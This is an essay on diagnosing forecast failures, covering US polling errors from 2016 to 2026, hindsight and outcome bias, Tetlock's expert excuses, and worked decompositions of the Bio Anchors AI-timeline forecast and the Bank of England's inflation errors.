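The polls in all five elections are consistent with a lean that appears only when Donald Trump is on the ballot. Josh Clinton, the political scientist who chaired AAPOR's review of the 2020 polls, suggested in an interview with Keeter (2021, *Q&A*) that the problem might be unique to Trump's candidacy, because the 2018 polls had done well. He said that the 2022 results would help to settle the question. The 2022 polls had almost no bias, and the 2024 polls, when Trump ran again, overstated support for the Democrats. Clinton made his suggestion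 before the 2022 and 2024 elections, so they are better evidence for it than the 2016 and 2020 elections, which inspired it.

On the other hand, polls for senator and governor overstated the Democrats by 4.1 points in 2014, before Trump had run for office. Pasek and colleagues seem right to conclude that it remains unclear whether the errors reflect a lasting change in polling or temporary features of three campaigns.

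### What became of the 2016 repairs

Kennedy and colleagues had identified two main causes of the 2016 error. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania made up their minds in the last week, and in Wisconsin they favoured Trump by nearly 30 points. If they would otherwise have split evenly, their choices moved the margin there by almost 4 points after many of the polls had finished. The other cause, described earlier, was that many state polls did not correct for education. When AAPOR (2017) released the findings, Courtney Kennedy, who chaired the review, said most of the factors were "fixable".

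Weighting polls by education looked like a convincing fix. The University of New Hampshire's pollster, Andrew Smith, told PolitiFact that his 2016 polls were the worst his centre had ever had, but that when he weighted them by education afterwards, "everything snapped back to being accurate". This was a weak test because he already knew the election result. A pollster can try several adjustments on an old poll, and one may well move it towards the right answer. The 2018 midterms were a fairer test, and the polls had almost no bias.

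By 2020 nearly all the state polls weighted by education, but the error was larger than in 2016. Clinton and colleagues found it in almost every state and with every method of interviewing. Late deciders could not explain it this time, because only about 5% of voters nationally decided in the last week, and their preference for Trump shifted the result by less than a point. Polls of races for senator and governor were off by 6 points, even more than the presidential polls. Clinton and colleagues also examined 13 sets of polling data that a pollster had matched to official records of who voted, and found that Biden's supporters were about as likely as Trump's to have turned out as they said they would.

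The panel suspected that people who answered polls differed politically from those who didn't, but could not prove it. So the correction for education may have fixed a real fault without protecting polls against the next one. In the interview, Keeter asked Clinton whether pollsters were playing "whack-a-mole" with their errors or had run into a perfect storm. Clinton favored the perfect-storm explanation, citing the pandemic, the record turnout and Trump's attacks on polls, but admitted that the panel couldn't prove that either.

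For 2024, many pollsters turned to political weighting, adjusting the sample to have the right mix of party supporters or of people who voted for each candidate last time. Nearly 70% of national polls did this, according to a Pew Research Center analysis that Rothschild cites. The choice was odd in one respect, because political weighting had not fully corrected the 2020 polls. But the overstatement of the Democrats fell from 4.6 points in 2020 to 2.7 in 2024, and the average error, ignoring direction, fell from 5.3 to 3.3.

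Pasek and colleagues asked whether pollsters had earned this improvement or had "luck[ed] into" it. They applied the new weighting to the raw answers from dozens of surveys. With demographic weights alone, the surveys overstated the Democrats by about 5 points, and adding the 2020 vote to the weights cut this to 3.4 points, so part of the improvement was real. But it also depended on most people voting in 2024 as they had in 2020, which pollsters could not control. Pasek and colleagues warned that weighting to the last electorate can make a poll slow to register a change in the next one.

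The repair had a less obvious drawback. In swing states, the scatter of polls around their average fell from 3.3 points in 2020 to 2.3 in 2024. Some observers suspected pollsters of *herding*, or nudging their results towards everyone else's. Herding would make new polls closer to the polls published just before them than to those published just after, but Pasek and colleagues found no such pattern. They attributed the agreement to similar methods. If the shared error still varies by 2.4 points between elections, the correlation between two polls has risen from about 0.35 to about 0.5, and any number of polls now provides at most as much information as two independent ones. A shared mistake about turnout would then affect nearly all the polls.

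That appears to have happened in 2026, although the counts are not yet final. The polls understated the Democrats by 3.5 points on average, and Morris, who had served on the 2024 panel, blames pollsters' models of who is likely to vote. The models that relied most on whether people had voted before seem to have been the least accurate. In Morris's own September and October polls, which he weighted by how people had voted in 2024, those who said they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15 points, close to the final margin of about 14. Morris and Nir (2026), in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, therefore still defend weighting by past vote. Morris has an interest in that conclusion because he uses the method. Kellner attributes about half of the error to a large swing among young voters.

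Pollsters can't easily blame their 2026 miss on bad luck, because the risk was known. Morris warned in September that the polls might be understating the Democrats, and The Washington Post warned in October that low turnout among Trump voters could cause this in polls calibrated to the 2024 electorate. But a simple correction for past errors would have done more harm than the turnout models did. Anyone who had subtracted 3.5 points from the Democrats' lead, to offset the average error in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, would have missed by 7 points.

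## Explanations given after the outcome is known

Morris and Kellner already knew which way the polls had erred when they explained the 2026 polling miss. Nearly every post-mortem begins with the outcome known, which can bias the review against the forecasters or in their favor. Reviewers tend to blame forecasters for missing things that were hard to see at the time, while forecasters are good at finding reasons why a miss doesn't count against them.

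### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group gave probabilities to four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same, but their account ended with a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. This was false for three of the four groups.

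| Outcome of the war | Average probability, no outcome announced | Average probability from the group that heard this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The last column adds up to 171%, although all the students had read the same account. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons like these. Announcing an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It roughly doubled the odds, and had more effect on unlikely outcomes. It also changed which evidence seemed to matter. Students told that the British had won gave the fact that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses a relevance rating of 5.8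 out of 7, while those told that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1.

Some of this shift could be honest learning. Fischhoff points out that judges who have seen the Gurkhas win two of four such wars may properly raise their estimate of a Gurkha win above 50% after another victory. To address this problem, he asked 80 students in his second experiment to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, so anything they learned from it should not have affected their answers. The announced outcome still gained 9.2 points. It gained 8.7 when 94 others guessed what students who didn't know the outcome had answered. A reviewer who tries to reconstruct what a forecaster could have seen is doing the same task.

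The benchmark forecast shows how much hindsight might matter. Suppose the evidence at the time supported a 5% chance of a score of 80% or more, while the original forecast, with Student t tails, gave it 0.9%. A reviewer who initially saw a 5% chance that the forecast was flawed should raise it to 22% after such a score. If hindsight makes the reviewer think the evidence supported twice the odds of that score, the reviewer ends at 35%. With the largest shift in Fischhoff's experiments, which multiplied the odds by 3.5, the reviewer ends at nearly 50%.

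Forecasters also misremember their own predictions. Before Richard Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Many events they had called extremely unlikely did take place, but they remembered giving such low probabilities to almost none of them. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff warns of "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

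People sometimes find an outcome less foreseeable after learning it. Participants in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* rated outcomes as 12.6 points less foreseeable once they had learned them, yet their memory of their own expectations moved 7.2 points towards what had happened. A forecaster with both reactions would conclude that nobody could have foreseen the result and that their own forecast had been fairly close.

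Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures and one success, a repeat of the second experiment with 890 participants. The newest attempt failed, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Hindsight Bias* that the original has low replicability. The general finding is better supported than the results from Fischhoff's particular stories, because other designs keep producing it. For example, 399 participants in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* remembered their pre-task confidence as closer to their actual performance than it had been, by about a third of a standard deviation.

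The remedies have had limited success. Telling people to ignore the outcome reduced the effect only from 10.8 to 9.2 points in Fischhoff's experiments, a difference that could be due to chance. Training people to judge their own abilities better made no detectable difference in the study of 399. Instructions worked better in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022), where participants lowered their estimates again when asked for a foresight judgement after a hindsight one.

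Tetlock took political experts back through the conditions that existed before the outcome. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, reports that this moved their recollections part of the way back to their real forecasts. But imagining alternative histories in detail made every alternative seem more likely, until the probabilities added up to far more than 100%. A similar exercise about the future had the same drawback. When experts split the question of whether Quebec would leave Canada into detailed scenarios, their probabilities added up to 158% on average, as Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. With a written forecast, reviewers don't have to rely on anyone's memory of what was predicted, though they can still misjudge what the evidence supported.

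### Outcome bias

A reviewer can know exactly what the odds were and still judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), which reports five experiments with undergraduates on medical decisions and monetary gambles. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The patient survives in one version and dies in another. Although the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, they rated the thinking behind the decision as better when the result was good. Those who were asked said that results should not count.

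The first experiment had only 20 participants. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one kind of outcome, and found the bias again.

The students had no good reason to judge the decision by its outcome, because a death that was 8% likely is not evidence about the quality of a decision made in full knowledge of that risk. Forecast reviewers, however, usually don't know whether the stated probability was right, so the outcome gives them some evidence about it. They show outcome bias when they revise their view of that probability more than the likelihood ratio justifies.

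One example is the American intelligence estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which was found to be false after the 2003 invasion. According to a passage of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* that Econlib reproduces, the political scientist Robert Jervis judged the estimate both reasonable and wrong. He also found correctable errors that had made the analysts too confident, though fixing them would not have changed the main conclusion.

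### The defences Tetlock recorded

Over about two decades, Tetlock collected 28,000 forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts. Many of the experts whose forecasts failed saw no reason to change their minds. In a talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007), he gave examples from the Iraq War: "It almost went my way", "I'll be proved right later" and "It was the right mistake to make under the circumstances". LeCompte lists seven defences from Tetlock's book. Experts said they were almost right, were wrong only on timing or had made the right mistake, or they blamed an improbable outside shock, a flawed test of the forecast, the hopeless unpredictability of the future or bad luck.

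Tetlock divided the experts by how they thought. *Hedgehogs* apply one big theory to everything, while *foxes* combine many small ideas and are more willing to drop them. Hedgehogs were less accurate and relied more on the defences after serious mistakes. Tetlock also measured how much each group changed its views, as a share of the change Bayes' rule required given their own stated probabilities.

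| | After a wrong forecast | After a right forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 80% |
| Foxes | 59% | 60% |

Foxes were slow to update after both hits and misses, but hedgehogs learned mainly from their hits. Suppose an expert gives a theory a 50% chance of being right. The theory gives each of two events an 80% chance, and its rival gives each a 20% chance. One event happens and the other doesn't, so the evidence cancels out and the expert should still be at 50%. With Tetlock's averages, a fox would end at about 48% and a hedgehog at 68%.

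These defences can still be true, because some forecasts are near misses. AI systems solved just enough problems to win gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. One fewer would have reversed the result of Christiano's bet but barely changed what anyone had learned about AI. A forecaster can fairly claim to have been "almost right" if they would also call a narrow success "almost wrong" and allow rivals the same defence. Collins notes that almost none of Tetlock's experts allowed it to rivals. Partial credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs, who had more of them, but they caught up with the foxes only when the credit was implausibly large.

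A forecaster can legitimately claim to have been wrong only on timing if they gave probabilities for later dates in advance, but the delay should still lower those probabilities. Suppose someone gave an event an 80% chance of happening within five years and a 95% chance within ten. If five years pass without it, the original forecast implies a 75% chance that it happens in the next five (15 of the remaining 20 percentage points), so a forecaster who still says 95% has changed the forecast without admitting it.

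An outside shock excuses a forecast that allowed for such shocks, or that was made on the stated assumption that none would happen. The rest of the forecast should also look right once the reviewer includes the shock that occurred. The Bank of England's staff could explain the 2022 inflation peak this way, but not the errors in the years that followed.

People who say they made "the right mistake" are usually defending a decision. Preparing for a flood that has a 10% chance may be sensible even if the river stays low. But a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% and announces 40% to be safe has given a bad forecast, and users who add their own safety margin will allow for the same risk twice. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to favour errors in the safer direction, the hedgehogs, forecasters who rely on one big idea, still did worse.

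Outcomes are often unpredictable, but a forecaster who believed this beforehand would have published wide intervals. The same applies to bad luck, as Goldman Sachs found with its 25-sigma days.

### A story fitted to noise

Reviewers can also invent a cause for something that happened by chance. In a 2013 paper on the *garden of forking paths*, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken explained how honest researchers do this. An analyst makes many small, reasonable choices after seeing the data. The analyst may run only one analysis, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different, so the usual 5% false alarm rate no longer applies.

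Someone looking for a change in how fast benchmark scores rise has to decide which year to start from, which systems to include and whether to plot scores or error rates. Five such choices with two options each give 32 possible analyses. Many of them overlap, so suppose they are equivalent to only ten independent ones. If each has a 5% chance of showing a change that isn't there, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

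A mistaken explanation for one forecast's error can make the next forecast worse. Suppose the top score on a test really rises by 10 points a year, with chance errors of about 5 points either way. The scores in the first four years are 16%, 34%, 44% and 46%. A straight line through them gives 60% for the fifth year, but the result is 68%. The forecaster sees the 22-point jump from the previous year, concludes that progress has sped up, and forecasts another gain of 22 points, to 90%, but the sixth score is 72%.

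| Response to the fifth score | Forecast for year six | Signed error | Average squared error, in multiples of the chance variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old line | 70% | +2 | 3.7 |
| Refit the line to all five scores | 76% | −4 | 2.1 |
| Declare a new era | 90% | −18 | 6.0 |

The new-era model does badly because it fits the last two scores perfectly, and half of what it treats as a trend is chance. The last column shows the average result if the forecaster faced this situation many times with fresh errors. On average, refitting the same line to all the scores would be the best response, even though keeping the old line happened to do better this time. So the forecaster should use the new data but shouldn't change the form of the model to match one point. If the pace had really doubled, the new-era forecast would have been the best of the three, and five scores are too few to tell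 whether it did.

### Telling an explanation from a rationalisation

A reviewer might explain the benchmark score of 80% by saying that AI laboratories had started training their systems on similar tasks. The easiest check is whether anyone wrote this explanation down before the result. If nobody did, it needs other support, though it could still be right, since people often look for causes only after a surprise.

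The reviewer should then ask what they would have said if the score had been 52%. If they would have said that training on similar tasks had kept progress steady, their explanation fits either result, so this result doesn't support it. Listing many reasons doesn't add support either. In Fischhoff's third experiment, students who had been told an outcome gave more reasons for their answers than students in the first experiment who hadn't, even though most of the outcomes they were told were false.

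Reviewers can test an explanation more strictly on cases they didn't use to build it. If training on similar tasks produced the 80%, scores should also have exceeded their forecasts on other tests that resemble the training tasks, and by a smaller margin on tests that don't. The reviewer should list the tests in each group before looking up the scores, so that the scores can't influence the grouping.

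The best evidence is a new forecast for which the rival explanations predict different results. Suppose the training explanation implies a score of 70% on a fresh set of questions, while the view that the original 80% was luck implies 55%, and each prediction has a 90% interval of plus or minus 15 points. A score of 70% would favour the training explanation by about four to one. A score halfway between the two predictions would favour neither, however well the training explanation seemed to fit the original score.

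### Lakatos on repairs

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole theories in 1970. After a failed prediction, scientists rarely give up a theory's central assumptions and instead change an auxiliary one. Lakatos thought this reasonable as long as the series of changes was *progressive*, meaning that it led to new predictions that rival theories don't make and some of those predictions came true. He called a series *degenerating* if it only accommodated facts that people already knew.

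Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed an unseen planet to explain why a known planet had departed from its predicted orbit, and he was right only the first time. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path that astronomers expected from Newton's theory. Le Verrier kept the theory and calculated where an unseen planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also failed to match the theory, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed a planet between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers searched for this planet, Vulcan, for decades and never confirmed it. Einstein accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

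Both of Le Verrier's repairs made a new prediction that astronomers could test, and nobody could have known in advance which would succeed. Critics of Lakatos, notably Paul Feyerabend, objected that his standard therefore lets scientists judge a theory only late. A degenerating theory may always recover, so there is no particular point at which waiting a little longer becomes unreasonable. Lakatos accepted that scientists could not judge a theory instantly, and asked defenders of a struggling theory to keep an honest public record of its failures.

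The objection is serious for forecasters because they have to publish again before they know whether a repair is progressive. Even an early success can mislead them. For example, weighting polls by education looked like a progressive repair in 2018 but not in 2020.

Forecasters can partly address this problem by adopting a repair gradually. A forecaster can publish an equally weighted average of the old method's forecast and the repaired one's. If the repaired method gave the next outcome four times the probability that the old method did, its weight rises to 80%. If the ratio is reversed, its weight drops to 20%, and the forecaster has lost little by trying it. The weights change only on questions where the two methods give different forecasts.

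## Finding which part of a forecast failed

A forecast has three parts, and each can be wrong while the others are right, so a forecaster has to find out which part failed before trying to repair it. The *inputs* are the numbers that someone puts into the forecast, such as next year's gas price. The *structure* is the set of rules that turns those numbers into a prediction. The *stated uncertainty* is the width and shape of the predictive distribution.

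### Replacing inputs one at a time

Once the outcome is known, a reviewer can rerun the forecast with one input's realised value in place of the assumed one, change nothing else, and see how much of the error disappears. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, called this a "rigorous method" for separating wrong assumptions about the outside world from faulty judgement or a misspecified model in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), a review he wrote at the Bank's request.

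Suppose the forecaster who expected a benchmark score of 50% had started from a top score of 30%. The forecaster assumed that AI laboratories would double the computing power of their largest training runs twice during the year, and estimated from similar tests that each doubling would add 10 points. The laboratories actually doubled it three times, and each doubling added 15 points on the similar tests. The actual benchmark score was 80%.

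| Inputs corrected | Forecast | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 + 2 × 10 = 50% | – |
| Number of doublings | 30 + 3 × 10 = 60% | 10 points |
| Gain per doubling | 30 + 2 × 15 = 60% | 10 points |
| Both | 30 + 3 × 15 = 75% | 25 points |

Correcting either input alone removes 10 points of error, but correcting both removes 25. The extra 5 points arise only because both inputs were wrong, and the reviewer will attribute them to whichever input is corrected last. A reviewer who corrects the number of doublings first will attribute 10 points to it and 15 to the gain per doubling. Starting with the gain per doubling reverses the shares. A Shapley decomposition averages each input's share over every possible order and gives 12.5 points each, but this is only a convention for dividing the extra 5 points.

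With both inputs corrected, the forecast is still 5 points too low. Its structure may have been wrong, because this test responds to computing power differently from the similar tests, or the score may have been high by luck. One leftover error isn't enough to tell which, but a series of errors in the same direction might be.

Input errors can also cancel. If the laboratories had doubled computing power four times and each doubling had added only 5 points, a result of 50% would have matched the forecast. Correcting only the number of doublings would then raise the forecast to 70% and create a 20-point error, so a correction can be right even when it makes the forecast less accurate.

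To test the stated uncertainty, the reviewer needs the range the forecaster thought plausible for each input. Suppose the forecaster considered one, two or three doublings equally likely, and gains of 5, 10 or 15 points per doubling equally likely. If the two inputs were independent, there was a one in nine chance (about 11%) of three doublings worth 15 points each, which would give a score of 75%. The forecaster's interval left only a 5% chance of a score above 65%, so it was too narrow given the forecaster's own beliefs.

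### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when someone would build transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. The forecast became known as Bio Anchors because she estimated how much computation such a system would need by comparison with biology, including the human brain. She then estimated how quickly developers would reach that amount. Her median estimate was about 2050.

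Developers can improve performance by using more computing power or by using it more efficiently. *Effective computing power* combines the two. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, which has similar inputs to Cotra's, defines it as the amount of computation that would give the same performance if algorithms had not improved. If developers triple their computing power in a year and halve the computation needed for a given result, their effective computing power grows sixfold.

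Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared Cotra's growth rates with Epoch AI's later measurements. His figures imply the 2.8 in this table:

| Growth per year | Forecast | Realised |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing power | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computing power | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Alexander describes the distance to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At constant growth, the time needed is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth rate:

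- at 3.6 times a year, 12 / 0.556 ≈ 22 years
- at 10.7 times a year, 12 / 1.029 ≈ 12 years.

This calculation is much cruder than Cotra's model and, counting from 2020, gives 2042 instead of about 2050, but it shows how much each input matters. Correcting algorithmic progress alone cuts the 22 years to 13, while correcting physical computing power alone cuts them to 18. Algorithmic progress accounts for about 8.5 of the ten lost years if the reviewer corrects it first, and about 6 if the reviewer corrects it last. The order makes no difference on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithms of the two growth rates add up. On that scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in growth.

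Alexander thinks Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but she left out the growing length of training runs. This was a gap in the model's structure, since the model had no parameter for that growth.

Alexander took Epoch AI's figures from a recalculation by John Crox (2025), *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. Crox used Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Bio Anchors, which models AI systems speeding up AI research. That model originally gave a date of about 2040 for AI that could automate the whole economy. Alexander writes that Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030, but Crox changed two inputs. He raised the growth rates, and he cut the computation required from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

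| Inputs changed | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Computation required | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is an average over three scenarios. Faster growth explains about five of the eleven years if that change is applied first and three if it is applied last, so Alexander overstates its effect. This matters because Crox calls the new growth rates uncontroversial but the lower requirement debatable.

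The realised growth rate is itself an estimate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also reports that models become three times cheaper to develop each year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a figure of about four times, with substantial uncertainty, and more than ten times for mathematics and coding. At ten times, the trillionfold increase would take less than eight years.

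Bio Anchors hasn't been proven wrong yet. Alexander judges it against current forecasts, which he says range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Reviewers can already check Cotra's inputs, but until transformative AI arrives, they can't calculate how much error remains after correcting them.

### When the author has flagged the weak input

Cotra wrote in the report, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That is a halving every 16 months, or progress of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra chose a slower rate of 1.3 times a year, or a halving roughly every 32 months. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at a transformative system that nobody has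 built.

If she had kept the 1.7, the crossing would have taken about 18 years. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about four of the ten lost years. Another five come from relying on image classifiers, which were a poor guide to the most advanced AI. Alexander reports that later research found the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with task difficulty, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

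The choice of 1.3 looks mostly like bad luck. Cotra also had a summary of an older study of six fields, in which the computation required had halved every 13 to 36 months. All this evidence implied progress of between 1.3 and 1.9 times a year, well short of 3. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, did no better two years later. When *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their predictions of hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency into Cotra's model, the median moved from 2050 to about 2090, further away from today's forecasts.

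The stated uncertainty is harder to defend. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values instead of distributions for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster who has barely researched a number has reason to give it a wide range. If Cotra had given a 20% chance to progress of 3 times a year and left her other inputs unchanged, the simple calculation would have given a 20% chance of crossing in 13 years, rather than the zero chance it gives with 1.3 as the only value. Her full model, which did have a wide distribution for the computation required, gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

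Cotra could have found this out before publishing by varying each input across its plausible range and seeing how far the date moved. At her growth rates, increasing the required computation by an order of magnitude delays the crossing by only 1.8 years. The requirement would have to be wrong by nearly five orders of magnitude to move the date as much as the error in algorithmic progress did, yet she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress of any component. The blogger nostalgebraist complained at the time that the elaborate model might depend on one or two rough guesses.

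By the definitions used here, her central estimate was largely unlucky and her uncertainty was misspecified. The flag counts in her favour because it showed reviewers where to look, and she also gave readers a tool for changing the inputs. But the flag didn't widen the forecast, and many people who quoted the 2050 date had probably never seen it.

### The Bank of England's inflation errors

The Bank of England's forecasts are well suited to this method because the Bank publishes their main inputs. It takes the future path of interest rates and energy prices from financial markets, and taxes and spending from announced government policy. In August 2021 it forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then return gradually to 2%. On quarterly figures, the error peaked at 8.2 percentage points at the end of 2022. The Bank had assumed a gas price for the third quarter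 of 2022 that was 77% below the actual price.

When staff at the Bank of England reran the forecast with actual energy prices, about 4 points of the 8.2-point error disappeared. They attribute most of the rest to other global factors. The forecast also used the interest rates that markets expected, but the Bank raised rates further, which held inflation down and made the forecast look a little better than it was.

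However, the staff did the energy calculation with their improved model, not the one behind the 2021 forecast, so the 4 points are the new model's estimate of the effect of actual energy prices. If the 2021 model would have turned the same prices into only 2.5 points of extra inflation, the other 1.5 points would be due to the old model's structure, and calling all 4 an energy surprise would hide that flaw. Running the correction through both models would show whether they differ in this way. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning from forecast errors*, the Bank's technical guide to these methods, that the results are "inherently model-specific".

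The old model did have relevant weaknesses. Bernanke found that COMPASS, the Bank's central model, had no detailed energy sector and assumed that people's long-run inflation expectations stayed fixed at 2%. It tended to bring inflation back to 2% too quickly. Staff already relied on it less and used judgement to correct it, but Bernanke thought that such corrections could hide problems in the models. They also built each forecast by making small adjustments to the previous one, so they could be slow to recognise that the economy had changed. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* suggests that the Bank relied too heavily on stable expectations when it assumed the rise in inflation was temporary.

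Bernanke didn't single the Bank out for blame. Other central banks had made similar errors, and the Bank's one-year-ahead inflation errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of outside forecasters. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large errors. These findings are good evidence of a common cause, but Bernanke allowed that it could be either a shock that nobody foresaw or a mistake that everybody made.

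The errors that followed the peak are harder to attribute to bad luck. Abiry and colleagues tested the Bank's wage forecasts over moving four-year windows and found that they were significantly too high before the pandemic and significantly too low after it. Random errors would not usually keep the same sign for so long. The staff's explanations include changes in the labour market and workers seeking higher pay to make up for higher prices. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, accept that unpredictable shocks explain some of the failure but say that the Bank also reacted too slowly. They show that the Bank could have estimated the new trend from its run of growing errors in one direction. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024) wrote more bluntly of "deep-seated failings" in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic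 Forecasting*.

A wrong input is not always bad luck. In February 2021 the Bank of England forecast high unemployment because it assumed that the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers, was about to end. Its convention was to use only announced policy. Most people expected the government to renew the scheme, and it soon did. Rerunning the forecast with the renewal included would correctly trace the error to that input, but the Bank had good reason to think the input was wrong when it made the forecast.

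### The Duhem–Quine problem

A theory yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't identify which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who extended it in 1951. In Le Verrier's two cases, the mistake with Uranus was in the list of known planets, and the mistake with Mercury was in Newton's theory.

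Written records of the inputs make it easier to tell which part of a forecast failed. Suppose that before the outcome is known, a reviewer gives a forecast's structure a 90% chance of being right and its main input a 60% chance, independently of each other. The forecast then misses by so much that at least one must be wrong, and the miss is equally likely whether one or both are wrong. The probability that the input was wrong rises from 40% to 87%, and that the structure was wrong from 10% to 22%. (These add up to more than 100% because both could be wrong.) A reviewer with different starting beliefs would divide the blame differently. But if the forecaster wrote the input down, both reviewers can compare it with what happened. If the input was right, the structure must be wrong; otherwise, the first reviewer's probability of a structural flaw falls back to 10%.

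Chance is another possible reason that a probabilistic forecast failed. The comparison also works only if someone can measure the input without relying on the model's structure. Gas has a market price that doesn't depend on anyone's model of inflation, but algorithmic progress has no such price. Epoch AI's figure of 3 times a year treats better algorithms as a multiplier on computing power, as Cotra's model does, and Crox concedes that they might not work that way. Correcting Cotra's input with that figure therefore assumes that part of her model's structure is right.

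Forecasters also can't record assumptions they never noticed. If a reviewer had corrected only the figures Cotra listed for spending, computing prices and algorithms, the effect of the longer training runs would have remained unexplained.

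## Forecasts of AI progress that missed in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of AI progress are harder to review than the Bank of England's, because most forecasters publish neither their inputs nor a full predictive distribution. But since late 2024, enough people have recorded numerical forecasts for a reviewer to apply many of the same tests.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast where several measures of AI would stand at the end of the year. The 421 respondents came mainly from its newsletter and its followers on X, and half of them expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

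| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
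| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | +$14.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | −1.4 |

The medians come without intervals, so they don't show whether any result was a miss in the strict sense. Two of the results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench figure is for one model on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. Four of the five benchmark errors are positive, but a fair coin has a 37.5% chance of landing on the same side in at least four of five flips, so the direction of the errors alone is weak evidence that people underestimated AI.

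Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations from respondents and found two likely reasons for the error on Cybench. Some respondents had noted that the test was hard but had not extrapolated from earlier scores. Others had expected AI laboratories to avoid reporting high scores, because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. Respondents could have questioned both assumptions at the time, so this looks more like misspecification than bad luck. On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above the maximum possible, which is about 1.82, an error that could be identified before the results were known.

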